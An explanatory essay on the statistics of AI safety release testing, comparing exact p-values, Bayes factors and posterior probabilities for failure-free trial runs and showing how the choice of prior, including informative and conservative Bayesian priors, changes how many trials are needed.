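Kass and Raftery call the categories a rough description of standards of evidence in scientific investigation and accept that the interpretation may depend on context. They cite criminal trials, for which the forensic statistician Ian Evett argued that forensic evidence alone should be conclusive only if the posterior odds are at least 1,000. The posterior odds in the running example are 19. With the uniform prior, the developer would need 6,905 trials without a failure to reach 1,000.

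*Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) examines when "decisive" evidence is decisive. It points out that a Bayes factor varies between repetitions of an experiment, so an analyst can ask how often decisive evidence would appear for a false hypothesis. In the running example, with the uniform prior, an unsafe model exactly at the threshold would produce a Bayes factor above 100 in favour of safety in about 82 percent of 3,000-trial tests.

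Some statisticians object to using the size of a Bayes factor to measure the strength of evidence. In *How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength*, Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans (2023) separate the direction of the evidence from its strength. The data support a claim if they raise its probability, or equivalently if the Bayes factor is above 1. They argue that an analyst needs a posterior probability to judge how strong the support is, because Bayes factors have no universal scale. They prefer a simpler ratio, the posterior probability of the claim divided by its prior probability. For the clean run this is 0.950 divided by 0.001, or 950. As a guide to release, this ratio has the same weakness as the Bayes factor, since it is large mainly because the prior probability was small. The developer would therefore still have to report the posterior probability of 0.950.

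Lavine and Schervish show in *Bayes Factors: What They Are and What They Are Not* that Bayes factors, when read as measures of support, share a logical flaw with p-values. A claim can score higher than a weaker claim that follows from it. Suppose the developer weakened the safety claim to "the failure rate is either below 1 in 1,000 or above 1 in 2". Every model that satisfies the original claim also satisfies the weaker one, so the weaker claim must be at least as probable. Yet after the clean run its Bayes factor is only 19, compared with 19,117 for the original. The two claims have almost the same posterior probability, but the uniform prior already gave the weaker one a probability of about one half, so the clean run raised its odds by a much smaller factor.

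A Bayes factor is useful when readers disagree about the prior odds but accept the priors within each hypothesis. The developer should publish those priors and the resulting posterior probability along with the factor. A verbal label adds nothing to these numbers and can hide extreme prior odds.

### The probability of future failures

A developer who releases a model also needs to know how many failures to expect from it. The posterior gives a forecast, called the posterior predictive distribution. If the failure rate were known to be θ, the probability of no failure in the next m uses would be (1 − θ)ᵐ. Since θ is uncertain, the developer averages this probability over the posterior. For a uniform prior and a clean run, the result is

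P(no failure in the next m uses) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

For a single use after 3,000 clean trials, the probability of no failure is 3,001/3,002, so the probability of a failure is 1 in 3,002. This is an instance of the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. The probability that many uses in a row will go without a failure is much lower:

| Future uses | Probability of no failure | Same, if the rate were exactly 1 in 3,002 |
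|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75.0% | 71.7% |
| 3,000 | 50.0% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 23.1% | 3.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | practically 0% |

The model has a 95 percent probability of being safe, but only an even chance of getting through another 3,000 uses without a failure. These numbers are consistent because a safe model can still fail, as long as it fails less than once in 1,000 uses on average. The last column shows the result of treating the average posterior rate, 1 in 3,002, as certain. This understates the chance of a long run without failures because it leaves out the possibility that the true rate is far lower.

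A company with many users will usually care more about the number of failures than about the chance of having none. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number by multiplying the number of queries by the observed failure rate. It tested each model on 9,000 responses, 100 for each of 90 prompts, and used the average failure rate per prompt. After a test with no failures, the observed rate is zero, so this method predicts zero failures for any number of queries. The posterior average of 1 in 3,002 instead gives an expected total of about 333 failures in a million queries. There is about a 5 percent chance of 1,000 or more, which corresponds to the chance that the model is unsafe.

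These forecasts assume that future uses resemble the test trials and that each is a fresh attempt. The second assumption can fail for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) considers tests in which an agent tries each stage of a dangerous task from a prepared starting point and never succeeds. These results are evidence about single attempts, but the risk after deployment comes from a campaign of many attempts and depends on whether an agent that fails at one stage has to start again from the beginning.

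Suppose a task has four stages and the agent has a 10 percent chance of passing each one. If the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt, it will need 40 attempts on average to finish. If every failure sends it back to the start, it will need about 11,110. A developer can therefore forecast how soon the agent will complete the task only if they know both the success rate at each stage and how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

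## When do the two approaches agree?

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the exact p-value and the uniform-prior probability that the model is unsafe differ by only 0.00005, because an identity links the binomial and beta distributions. Whether the agreement extends further depends on the prior, the direction of the claim and which Bayesian number the developer reports.

### Why the two numbers nearly match

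The random-number argument from the exact test also proves the identity. Each trial gets a random number between 0 and 1 and fails if that number is below θ₀. If the n numbers are sorted from smallest to largest, there are k or fewer failures exactly when the number in position k + 1 is at least θ₀, so the p-value is the probability of that event.

For the number in position k + 1 to land close to some value t, k of the other numbers must be below t and the remaining n − k − 1 must be above it. Its density at t is therefore proportional to

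tᵏ × (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

This is the density of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, so as long as at least one trial did not fail,

P(0 | n, θ₀) + … + P(k | n, θ₀) = area under the Beta(k + 1, n − k) curve above θ₀

The left side is the p-value, and the right side is the posterior probability that the model is unsafe under a particular prior. Updating adds k to the prior's first parameter and n − k to its second, so that prior is Beta(1, 0). Its density is proportional to 1/(1 − θ), which rises so steeply near a failure rate of 1 that the area under it is infinite. The prior is therefore improper, meaning that it is not a probability distribution, but the posterior is proper once at least one trial ends without a failure.

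That one trial turns Beta(1, 0) into Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior. An analyst with a uniform prior is therefore in the same position as one who started from Beta(1, 0) and added an imaginary trial without a failure. The uniform-prior probability that the model is unsafe equals the p-value for k failures in n + 1 trials. The extra trial changes the result only if the first n trials contain exactly k failures and the extra one fails too, so the difference between the two numbers is

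θ₀ × P(k | n, θ₀)

This can never exceed θ₀, which is 0.001 in the running example.

| Failures in 3,000 trials | Exact p-value | Probability unsafe (uniform prior) | Bayes factor, safe over unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0497 | 0.0497 | 19,117 |
| 1 | 0.1990 | 0.1988 | 4,025 |
| 2 | 0.4231 | 0.4229 | 1,364 |

The p-value agrees with the posterior probability in every row of the table, but the Bayes factor differs greatly from both. With two failures, the model fails the exact test by a wide margin, and the posterior probability that it is unsafe is 42 percent. Yet the Bayes factor is 1,364, which is "decisive" evidence of safety on Jeffreys's scale. It is this large because the uniform prior puts the odds of safety at only 1 to 999.

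Yin and Shi (2020), in *Demystify Lindley's Paradox by Interpreting P-value as Posterior Probability*, give a formula that links the Bayes factor to the p-value. If the prior odds are even, the Bayes factor for safe over unsafe is (1 − p)/p, which is 19.1 for the clean run. In their examples the threshold is one half, so a uniform prior makes the odds even. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a uniform prior doesn't give even odds, and the Bayes factor is about 999 times what the formula gives. *Curiouser and Curiouser*, a blog post about one-sided tests, rightly says that with uninformative priors, the Bayes factor and the posterior are only "sometimes directly related" to the one-sided p-value.

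### A looser match in the other direction

If an auditor wants to show that a model's failure rate is above the threshold, the p-value is the probability of getting at least as many failures as were observed if the true rate equals the threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, seven failures in 3,000 trials give a p-value of 0.033, while a uniform prior gives a probability of 0.012 that the failure rate is below the threshold.

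The Beta(0, 1) prior reproduces this p-value exactly, and the uniform prior equals Beta(0, 1) plus one imaginary failure. When failures are rare, adding one imaginary failure changes the result far more than adding one imaginary trial without a failure. The developer's p-value and posterior match so closely because the developer is testing whether the failure rate is low, and for that test the uniform prior differs from the prior that reproduces the p-value by only one imaginary trial without a failure.

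Shi and Yin make the broadest claim of agreement in *P-value* (2018), a preprint that became *Reconnecting p-Value and Posterior Probability Under One- and Two-Sided Tests* (2021). They claim that the one-sided p-value is equivalent to the posterior probability of the null hypothesis (the hypothesis that a test tries to reject). In one check, they generated random outcomes for hypothetical medical trials of 20, 50, 100 and 500 patients, where the treatment must show a response rate above 20 percent. They compared the exact p-value with the posterior probability under a uniform prior and report that the two were nearly equal in every case.

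The two methods agree less closely in the smallest trials. If 7 of 20 patients respond, the exact p-value is 0.087 and the posterior probability of the null hypothesis is 0.043, so only the Bayesian test would reject at the 5 percent level. Shi and Yin's general argument for agreement is that the posterior becomes approximately normal in large samples. This argument offers little support in the running example, where a model at the threshold would fail only three times on average and the posterior is strongly skewed. The developer can instead rely on the beta identity, which needs no approximation.

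### The lowest posterior that a fair prior can give

The identity concerns two particular priors. *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem* (Casella and Berger, 1987) compares the p-value with the results of whole classes of priors. Casella and Berger tested whether a quantity, such as a treatment's effect, is at most zero or above zero, using one measurement x. They called a prior impartial if it gives each hypothesis probability one half, and they looked for the lowest posterior probability of the null hypothesis within each class of impartial priors.

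Their main theorem assumes three things about the measurement. Changing the true value must shift the measurement's distribution without altering its shape, and that shape must be symmetric. The distribution must also have a monotone likelihood ratio, which means that as the measurement increases, the evidence for a larger true value over a smaller one never weakens.

If x is above zero and these conditions hold, the lowest posterior over all priors that are symmetric around zero with a single peak there equals the p-value. In general, no proper prior reaches this minimum, but the posterior approaches it as the prior spreads out over the whole number line. If the class also includes symmetric priors with more than one peak, the lowest posterior is at or below the p-value. Over all priors that give each side of zero a probability of one half, the lowest posterior is zero, but Casella and Berger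 consider that class too broad to be of practical interest.

When the failure rate is near zero, only one of the three conditions holds. The likelihood ratio is monotone, because more failures always favour a higher rate over a lower one. But the failure count is skewed, and its spread grows with the rate. The rate also can't be negative, so a prior symmetric around 1 in 1,000 can't extend beyond the range 0 to 2 in 1,000.

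Casella and Berger also worked through cases that break their conditions, and one almost exactly matches the clean run. When θ is small, the probability of a clean run is close to e^(−nθ), which has the same form as their example of a measurement with an exponential distribution. Their x corresponds to nθ₀, the expected number of failures at the threshold, which is 3 here. Their p-value is e^(−x), and their formula for the lowest posterior, over uniform priors centred on the boundary, simplifies to 1/(eˣ + 1). For x = 3 these are 0.0498 and 0.0474, and the exact binomial calculation gives 0.0497 and 0.0473. The p-value is therefore slightly above the lowest posterior instead of equal to it.

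The table below shows the result of 3,000 trials with no failures under four priors. Each prior gives even odds that the model is safe, and the p-value is 5.0 percent in every case.

| Prior for the failure rate | Probability unsafe after the clean run |
|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 2 in 1,000 | 4.7% |
| Uniform from 0.5 to 1.5 in 1,000 | 18% |
| Uniform from 0.9 to 1.1 in 1,000 | 43% |
| Equal probability for each factor of ten, from 1 in a million to 1 | 0.25% |

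In the first three rows, the p-value is roughly a lower limit on the posterior, as the theorem suggests. The narrower the prior, the less 3,000 trials help distinguish safe rates from unsafe ones, and the closer the posterior stays to one half. The last prior is also symmetric, but on a logarithmic scale. It gives much of its probability to rates so low that a run with no failures is almost certain, and the posterior falls to a twentieth of the p-value. For rates near zero, then, the p-value is a lower limit only if the prior is symmetric in the rate itself, and a developer could reasonably use a logarithmic scale instead.

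Greenland and Poole (2013) recommend reading a one-sided p-value as a lower limit on the posterior probability that the estimate is on the wrong side of the null value. They say the limit holds when the prior is normal or uniform and centred on the null value. They state this for differences and log ratios, whose estimates are often roughly normal. The estimate from a clean run is far from normal, so the developer can't assume the limit holds there without checking.

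### What the published replies add

Several of the six comments printed with Casella and Berger's paper were about how useful a lower limit on the posterior is. Pratt argued that a small lower limit is almost useless because the actual posterior may be far above it. He thought it was more important that the posterior itself is usually close to the p-value in ordinary one-sided problems, if the sample is not small and the prior is not jagged. Dickey thought the paper supported critics of p-values, since it implied that reasonable priors give the null hypothesis a higher probability than the p-value.

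Morris's comment is the most useful for release testing because his example uses a binomial count. A candidate wants to know whether more than half of voters support him. In past elections, his party has always received between 40 and 60 percent of the vote, so Morris uses a normal prior centred on 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points. He then considers three surveys whose p-values are all about 0.02.

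| Survey | Share in favour | Posterior probability that he is behind |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 20.4% |
| 115 of 200 | 57.5% | 4.7% |
| 1,046 of 2,000 | 52.3% | 2.4% |

In Morris's election example, only the largest survey gives a posterior close to the p-value. The smallest survey shows 75 percent support for a candidate whom nobody expects to get more than 60 percent. That result would be surprising even if he were ahead, so it is only weak evidence that he is. Morris concludes that the p-value matches the posterior only when the test has good power at typical values under the alternative hypothesis.

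For a developer, those are the failure rates that a safe model would typically have. The 3,000-trial test has good power at 1 in 10,000 but not at 1 in 2,000. A developer who expects rates close to the limit, on either side, is like Morris's candidate with the small survey and should expect a posterior probability of danger well above the p-value, such as the 18 percent in the second row of the earlier table.

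Casella and Berger accepted much of this in their reply. They wrote that the two measures certainly will not agree when prior information is sharp, and that they had not claimed the measures should always agree. They had argued that in one-sided problems the p-value lies within or at the edge of the range of reasonable posteriors. This was worth showing because a companion paper in the same issue had found a large gap in a different kind of test.

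### Testing whether the rate equals the threshold

*Testing a Point Null Hypothesis* (Berger and Sellke, 1987; this is James Berger, not Casella's co-author Roger Berger) deals with hypotheses that a quantity has one exact value, for example that a treatment has no effect. The prior must then put some probability, usually one half, on that single value and spread the rest over the other values.

Berger and Sellke found that when a test of whether a normal mean equals a specific value gives a two-sided p-value of 0.05, the posterior probability of the null is at least about 0.3. This holds for any prior that gives the null a probability of one half and spreads the rest symmetrically around it, with a density that never rises away from the null. For one conventional prior, the posterior probability of the null is 0.52 with 50 observations and 0.82 with 1,000, although the p-value is 0.05 in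 both cases.

If the p-value stays fixed while the sample grows, the posterior probability of a point null hypothesis approaches 1. This is Lindley's paradox, which the statistician Dennis Lindley described in 1957. In a larger sample, an estimate with a p-value of 0.05 is closer to the null value. The alternative hypothesis spreads its prior probability over a wide range of values, most of which predict the data badly, so the null predicts the data better than the alternative does overall.

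Yin and Shi show how the two approaches can conflict, using a count of 28,298 boys in 56,099 births. The two-sided p-value for the hypothesis that exactly half of births are boys is 0.036, low enough to reject it at the 5 percent level. Yet the hypothesis has a posterior probability of 95 percent if half the prior is placed on that exact value and the rest is spread uniformly. The two approaches agree closely when the hypothesis is that the proportion of boys is at most one half. The exact one-sided p-value is then 0.0181, and the posterior probability of the hypothesis under a uniform prior is 0.0179.

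The two approaches also disagree if the developer tests "θ equals 0.001" against "θ differs from 0.001". The clean run of 3,000 trials has probability 0.0497 under the first hypothesis and an average probability of 1/3,001 under the second, with a uniform prior. The Bayes factor in favour of equality is therefore 0.0497 × 3,001, or about 149. Starting from even odds, the developer would be 99.3 percent sure that the failure rate is exactly 0.001, while the one-sided exact test rejects that rate at the 5 percent level.

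The comparison slightly exaggerates the conflict, because the natural frequentist counterpart is a two-sided test. Doubling the smaller tail probability gives a p-value of 0.099, so the two-sided test does not reject equality. But after a somewhat longer run of 3,688 trials without a failure, it does reject equality, while the Bayes factor in favour of equality is still about 92.

This is no reason to doubt the release test, because equality is the wrong hypothesis to test. The alternative, that θ differs from 0.001, includes both a model that fails 1 time in 10,000 and one that fails half the time. Thirty failures in 3,000 trials would also refute equality, but nobody would release a model with that result.

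As before, the Bayes factor is large almost entirely because it compares safe models with models that fail very often. The 3,000 trials without a failure still favour evenly spread safe rates over a rate exactly at the limit by 6.4 to 1. But under the prior that puts half its probability on that exact limit, they raise the probability of safety only from 0.05 percent to 0.6 percent, because the prior made safety so unlikely to begin with.

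Putting a lump of prior probability on an exact value makes sense when there is reason to think that value might be true. Berger and Sellke had such cases in mind, and in their reply to the comments they gave the example of testing vitamin C against colds, where many people believe the effect is close to zero. They agreed that there is no such reason in Morris's election. A release threshold is like the election, because someone chose the limit of 1 in 1,000 and the model's failure rate has no tendency to equal it. A developer who adjusts a model until it barely passes might produce rates that cluster near the limit, but would still need to know which side of it the model is on.

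One of Berger and Sellke's criticisms could also apply to one-sided tests. They attribute most of the gap between the two approaches to calculating the p-value from all results at least as extreme as the observed one, rather than from the observed result alone. This makes no difference when a run has zero failures, because no result is more extreme and the p-value is the probability of the observed result.

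With two failures, it does matter whether a Bayesian learns the exact count or only that it was two or fewer. In *Bayesian questions with frequentist answers*, Guth and Namjoo (2023) show that if a Bayesian knows only that the result was at least as extreme as some value, the posterior for each possible rate is its prior multiplied by the p-value calculated at that rate, divided by the average p-value over the prior. With a uniform prior and 3,000 trials, the probability that the model is unsafe is 22 percent given two or fewer failures and 42 percent given exactly two. The p-value of 0.423 therefore matches the posterior probability based on the exact count, even though it is the sum of the probabilities of zero, one and two failures.

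### What differs when the numbers match

Suppose the developer uses the plan that allows up to two failures in 6,294 trials. The plan's 5 percent error rate doesn't depend on how many failures a particular model has. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the model is unsafe is 5.0 percent if it passes with two failures but 0.18 percent if it passes with none. The p-values are almost the same as these posteriors, so a model that passes with no failures has a p-value of about 0.18 percent, even though the plan's error rate is still 5 percent.

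*Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?* (Berger, 2003) traces this difference to the founders of the rival methods. Ronald Fisher and Harold Jeffreys both objected that a fixed error rate doesn't reflect how strong the evidence turned out to be. Jerzy Neyman wanted the average error that statisticians report over many uses of a test to match the average error they actually make, and he criticised p-values for lacking this property. Berger adds that Fisher's and Jeffreys's numbers would often be similar in one-sided tests, although the two men would have interpreted them differently.

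A posterior probability also matches a long-run frequency, but only across models whose failure rates are distributed as the prior assumes. If the failure rates of the tested models were spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 5 percent of those that completed 3,000 trials without a failure would be unsafe. In the earlier example of a laboratory where 990 of 1,000 models were unsafe, 87 percent of the models that passed were unsafe. A developer there who used a uniform prior would report only about a 5 percent probability that a model that passed was unsafe. The exact test's limit on false releases would still hold in that laboratory.

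The posterior is also supposed to be a probability that someone would act on. Gelman (2015) considers a result with a two-sided p-value of 0.2, which under a uniform prior gives a 90 percent probability that the effect is positive. He doesn't believe that probability and would not offer 9 to 1 odds on it. The developer with a clean run can ask whether they would offer 19 to 1 odds that the model's failure rate is below the threshold. If not, the uniform prior does not describe their beliefs about the model, and they need a different prior even though this one reproduces the p-value.

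## Which prior can a developer defend?

A developer who does not believe the uniform prior needs another one, and that choice can affect the result more than the trials do. Depending on the prior, the number of trials without a failure needed to reach a 95 percent probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 can be about 3,000 or fewer than 20.

### Default priors

The best-known alternative to the uniform prior is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which gives more probability to rates near 0 and near 1. Harold Jeffreys derived it from a rule under which analysts reach the same conclusions whether they describe a model by its failure rate or by a transformation of that rate, such as its logarithm. The uniform prior lacks this property. It makes a rate between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 a hundred times more probable than a rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, while a prior spread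 evenly over the logarithm of the rate would give both ranges the same probability.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) compares the two priors and notes that regulatory guidance suggests the Jeffreys prior for this kind of count. The table below shows the running example under both priors and under Beta(0.1, 1), which assigns a 50% probability to the model being safe before any testing.

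| Prior | Probability of safety before testing | Clean trials needed for 95% | Probability unsafe after 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.1% | 2,994 | 5.0% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 2.0% | about 1,920 | 1.4% |
| Beta(0.1, 1) | 50% | about 580 | 0.16% |

With the Jeffreys prior, the developer needs over 1,000 fewer trials. Lowering the prior's first parameter reduces the number further, and there is no natural place to stop. A Beta(0.007, 1) prior gives a 95 percent probability that the failure rate is below the threshold before the developer has run any trials.

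The trials can't show which of these priors is right. The priors differ in how steeply the density rises as the failure rate approaches zero, and a run without failures is almost equally probable at a rate of 1 in a million and at 1 in a billion. Zhao and colleagues object similarly to priors that analysts choose for mathematical convenience, because such a prior adds "extra, unjustified assumptions" to what the analyst knows, and the conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions when there are few or no failures.

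Switching priors can also move the posterior and the Bayes factor in opposite directions. After the clean run, the probability of safety is 98.6 percent under the Jeffreys prior and 95.0 percent under the uniform prior. But the Bayes factor is much lower under the Jeffreys prior, about 3,400 against 19,117. The Jeffreys prior starts with odds of safety of about 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 999, so the odds can rise by a smaller factor and still end up higher.

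Giving a model even odds of being safe amounts to claiming that half of all comparable models fail less than once in 1,000 times, so it is not a neutral starting point. Even odds also leave the shape of the prior open. Under the four even-odds priors compared earlier with Casella and Berger's results, the probability that the model is unsafe after the same failure-free run ranges from 0.25 to 43 percent.

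### What an unsafe model looks like

The Bayes factor doesn't depend on the prior odds, but it does depend on how the prior spreads probability within each hypothesis, especially the unsafe one. A developer who reports only the Bayes factor therefore still has to defend part of the prior. In the next table, the prior over safe rates is always uniform between 0 and 1 in 1,000, and only the prior over unsafe rates changes.

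| Unsafe failure rates | Bayes factor after 3,000 clean trials | Probability of safety from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 | 19,117 | 99.995% |
| Spread evenly from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 | 1,894 | 99.95% |
| Spread evenly from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 172 | 99.4% |
| Spread evenly from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 | 20 | 95% |
| Exactly 1 in 1,000 | 6.4 | 86% |

If the developer also replaces the spread of safe rates with a single rate of 1 in 2,000, the factor falls to the likelihood ratio of 4.5. The trials are the same in every case. In the first three rows, multiplying the highest failure rate the prior allows by ten makes the evidence for safety look about ten times stronger, because the unsafe probability then falls almost entirely on models that would have failed dozens of times or more.

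Fixing the unsafe rate at the threshold is the most cautious choice for a clean run, since no other unsafe rate makes a clean run as probable. It also puts a ceiling on the Bayes factor. The earlier limit of about 20 on the likelihood ratio applies here too, since an average over safe rates can't exceed the highest ratio in it. A clean run at the threshold has a probability equal to the p-value, so the ceiling is

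1/p = 1/0.0497 ≈ 20

A developer could reach this ceiling only by assuming that a safe model never fails at all.

The same ceiling holds when there are failures, although the proof takes one more step. Pick any safe rate θ and compare how probable each possible count is at θ and at θ₀. This ratio is highest for zero failures and falls as the count rises, because more failures always favour the higher rate. Every count from 0 to k therefore has a ratio at least as large as the ratio for k itself. Adding up over those counts gives

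P(k or fewer failures | θ) ≥ (ratio for k) × p

The left side can't exceed 1, so the ratio for k is at most 1/p. An average of the ratio over safe rates can't exceed 1/p either. With one failure in 3,000 trials, the p-value is 0.199 and the ceiling is about 5, but the highest factor any safe prior can reach is about 2.5.

If a developer reports a Bayes factor well above 1/p, the excess must come from prior weight on failure rates above the threshold. The developer should explain why those rates were plausible for this model.

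### Nineteen clean trials

The danger is greatest when a developer gives even odds that the failure rate is above or below the threshold and also spreads the probability evenly within each side. Each choice sounds reasonable by itself. Together, for a threshold of 1 failure in 1,000, they let a developer report a 95 percent probability that the model is below the threshold after only 19 trials without a failure. This is because the Bayes factor after a short run of n such trials is roughly n + 1, and for 19 trials it is 20.2.

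A model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would complete those 19 trials without a failure 98 percent of the time, and a model with a rate of 1 in 100, ten times the limit, would do so 83 percent of the time.

The calculation is correct. If half of all models were safe and the other half had failure rates spread evenly up to 1, an unsafe model would typically fail about half its trials, and 19 trials would expose nearly all unsafe models. But a developer whose model has already been through safety training has good reason to expect that an unsafe model would exceed the limit by only a modest factor.

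If the unsafe rate is fixed at the threshold, the 19 trials could raise the probability of safety from 50 percent to at most 50.5 percent. The developer would need about 4,450 trials without a failure to raise it from 50 to 95 percent, with safe rates still spread evenly.

### Records of earlier models

A developer usually knows something about a new model before testing it, most obviously how earlier versions performed. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several kinds of evidence that can support a prior for safety-critical software, including the track record of similar systems, formal analysis of the code and improvements in the development process. A prior built from such evidence is called informative.

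Suppose the previous version of the model failed once in 5,000 trials, with the same prompts and grading rule. Updating a uniform prior on those results gives Beta(2, 5000). If the developer uses this as the prior for the new version, the probability that the new version is unsafe is 4.0 percent before anyone has tested it, so it would already meet a 95 percent standard.

Few people would accept that, so analysts discount old data. A simple method, called a power prior, multiplies the old counts by a weight between 0 and 1 before adding them to the prior. At a weight of 0.1, 5,000 old trials count as 500 and the single failure counts as 0.1.

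| Weight on the old trials | Probability of safety before new testing | New clean trials needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 2,994 |
| 10% | 35% | about 2,680 |
| 50% | 83% | about 1,400 |
| 100% | 96% | 0 |

The weight given to the old trials decides the outcome, but it can't be worked out from those trials. It depends on how much failure rates change between versions, which a developer can learn only from a series of past releases. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a prior's strength separately from its centre. It estimates the centre from public evaluations of other systems, giving each benchmark equal influence so that a very large one cannot dominate. Such records are useful only if they concern the same kind of failure. The resulting average over all the paper's records is a success rate of about 0.51, which is a sensible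 starting point for an unfamiliar accuracy benchmark, but for a threshold of 1 in 1,000 it would have much the same fault as the uniform prior.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) suggests using an older model's results as the prior for a newer one, or a base model's results for a fine-tuned one, and reports more accurate rankings of eight updated models after only a few new trials. A somewhat wrong prior is tolerable in a ranking, where it may put a model a place or two out of order, but in a release test the same error can let an unsafe model pass.

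*AgentAssay* (2026) is a method for testing whether an update has made an AI agent worse. It starts both versions from the same beta prior, updates each with its own trials, and computes the probability that the new version's pass rate is lower by more than a set margin. The old version's results therefore don't count as evidence about the new version. But the method only compares the two versions, so if the old version's failure rate was above the safety threshold, a new version that is no worse could still be above it too.

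### When the new model differs in kind

The weight on old data assumes that the new version is a noisy copy of the old one. But a new model may have abilities that the old one lacked, or respond to kinds of prompts that the old one could not parse. Its failures could then have different causes, and 5,000 trials of its predecessor would provide no evidence about them. Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem when they used past trends to forecast how often human drivers would have to take over from Waymo's self-driving cars. Even a forecasting method with a good record can't give high confidence in the forecast that matters, which is for the period after the latest change, because that change might have broken the trend.

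Allowing for this with a mixture prior hardly helps. Suppose a developer gives the old record a 50 percent chance of being relevant and uses a uniform prior otherwise. A clean run of 3,000 trials has a probability of 39 percent under the Beta(2, 5000) prior and 1 in 3,001 under the uniform prior, so it strongly favours the old record. Even if the developer had given the record only a 1 percent chance of being relevant, the clean run would raise that to 92 percent. The fallback prior has to give substantial weight to failure rates only slightly over the limit, because otherwise a clean run this long will count heavily against it.

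The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it wants to release the model and usually chooses the prior. An exact test gives the developer less room to influence the result, because once α, the threshold and the trial plan are fixed, nobody has to decide how likely the model was to be unsafe before testing.

The usual reply is that a stated prior can be audited. A regulator can ask which records support it and recompute the result with a different one, since the update needs only n and k. Kaur includes the prior odds in a template of what developers should publish with every result that shows no harmful outputs, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion was there before testing. This works only if the developer publishes the prior before the trials. Otherwise the developer could search for a prior that gives 95 percent, which is easy to find, as the tables above show.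 Publishing the prior also doesn't remove the conflict of interest, which Kaur argues only independent evaluation can address.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The priors so far all assign a probability to every possible range of failure rates, which requires far more knowledge than anyone has about a new model. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the standard method of updating a beta prior as a simplified baseline that requires precise prior knowledge. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs and reports the lowest posterior probability of safety that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

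The method comes from assessing safety-critical software, such as the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood, Povyakalo and Wright introduced it in 2011. Strigini and Povyakalo used it in 2013 for software that might contain no faults, to find the lowest probability that the software would survive a given number of future demands. Zhao and colleagues later applied the method to self-driving cars.

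In the simplest case, the assessor specifies only one thing about the prior, a confidence c that the failure rate is at most some value ε, well below the threshold. Engineers often take ε from the design target. For example, the assessor might be 50 percent confident that the model fails at most once in 10,000 times.

The least favourable prior for a clean run is the one that gives the lowest posterior probability of safety among all priors consistent with the assessor's statement.

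1. The opponent must place probability c somewhere between 0 and ε. A clean run is least probable at the highest rate in that range, so the opponent puts all of it at ε, where the trials will support it least.
2. The remaining 1 − c must go above ε. Any of it placed between ε and the threshold would count as safe, so the opponent moves all of it to the threshold or beyond.
3. Among the unsafe rates, a clean run is most probable at the lowest, so the opponent puts the whole 1 − c at the threshold. (Zhao and colleagues count a rate exactly at the threshold as acceptable and put it just above, which gives the same number.)

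Only two rates are left, and the posterior odds of safety after n clean trials are

posterior odds = [c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − ε) / (1 − θ₀)]ⁿ

The first bracket is the prior odds and the second is the Bayes factor. With ε at 1 in 10,000, 3,000 trials without a failure give a Bayes factor of 14.9. An assessor who began 50 percent confident that the model is safe can then claim a probability of at least 93.7 percent. A starting confidence of 10 percent rises to at least 62 percent, and one of 90 percent rises to at least 99.3 percent.

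Setting the posterior odds to 19 gives the number of clean trials needed for a 95 percent probability:

| What the assessor believes | c = 10% | c = 50% | c = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate at most 1 in 2,000 | 10,276 | 5,885 | 1,494 |
| Failure rate at most 1 in 10,000 | 5,710 | 3,270 | 830 |
| Failure rate exactly zero | 5,140 | 2,943 | 747 |

The confidence c matters much more than the target ε once the target is well below the limit. Setting ε to 0, which allows for the possibility that the model never fails, reduces the number of trials by only about a tenth compared with setting it to 1 in 10,000. In the last row, where ε is 0, the Bayes factor is 1/p, the upper bound proved earlier.

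A conservative Bayesian analysis can therefore require fewer trials than an exact test. With 90 percent prior confidence, the assessor needs 830 clean trials where the exact test needs 2,995, and a model exactly at the threshold would complete those 830 trials without a failure about 44 percent of the time. The method uses the worst case only for the parts of the prior that the assessor didn't specify. If the 90 percent is unjustified, so is the conclusion. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. A standard frequentist analysis by the RAND Corporation required 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The conservative analysis required 69 million if the assessor was already 90 percent confident that the car's fatality rate was at most a hundredth of the human rate, and 476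 million if the assessor was 10 percent confident.

### How much the rest of the curve was worth

Assuming a full prior without justifying its shape can greatly reduce the number of trials required. Beta(0.1, 1) gives a 40 percent probability to failure rates of at most 1 in 10,000, and a developer who adopts the whole curve needs about 580 clean trials to reach 95 percent confidence. If the developer can defend only the 40 percent figure, conservative inference requires about 3,730. The difference of 3,150 trials comes entirely from the assumed shape of the rest of the curve. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) illustrates the same gap with an assessor who is 75 percent confident in a target. A beta prior that matches this belief always gives more confidence than the conservative analysis, as would any other matching prior.

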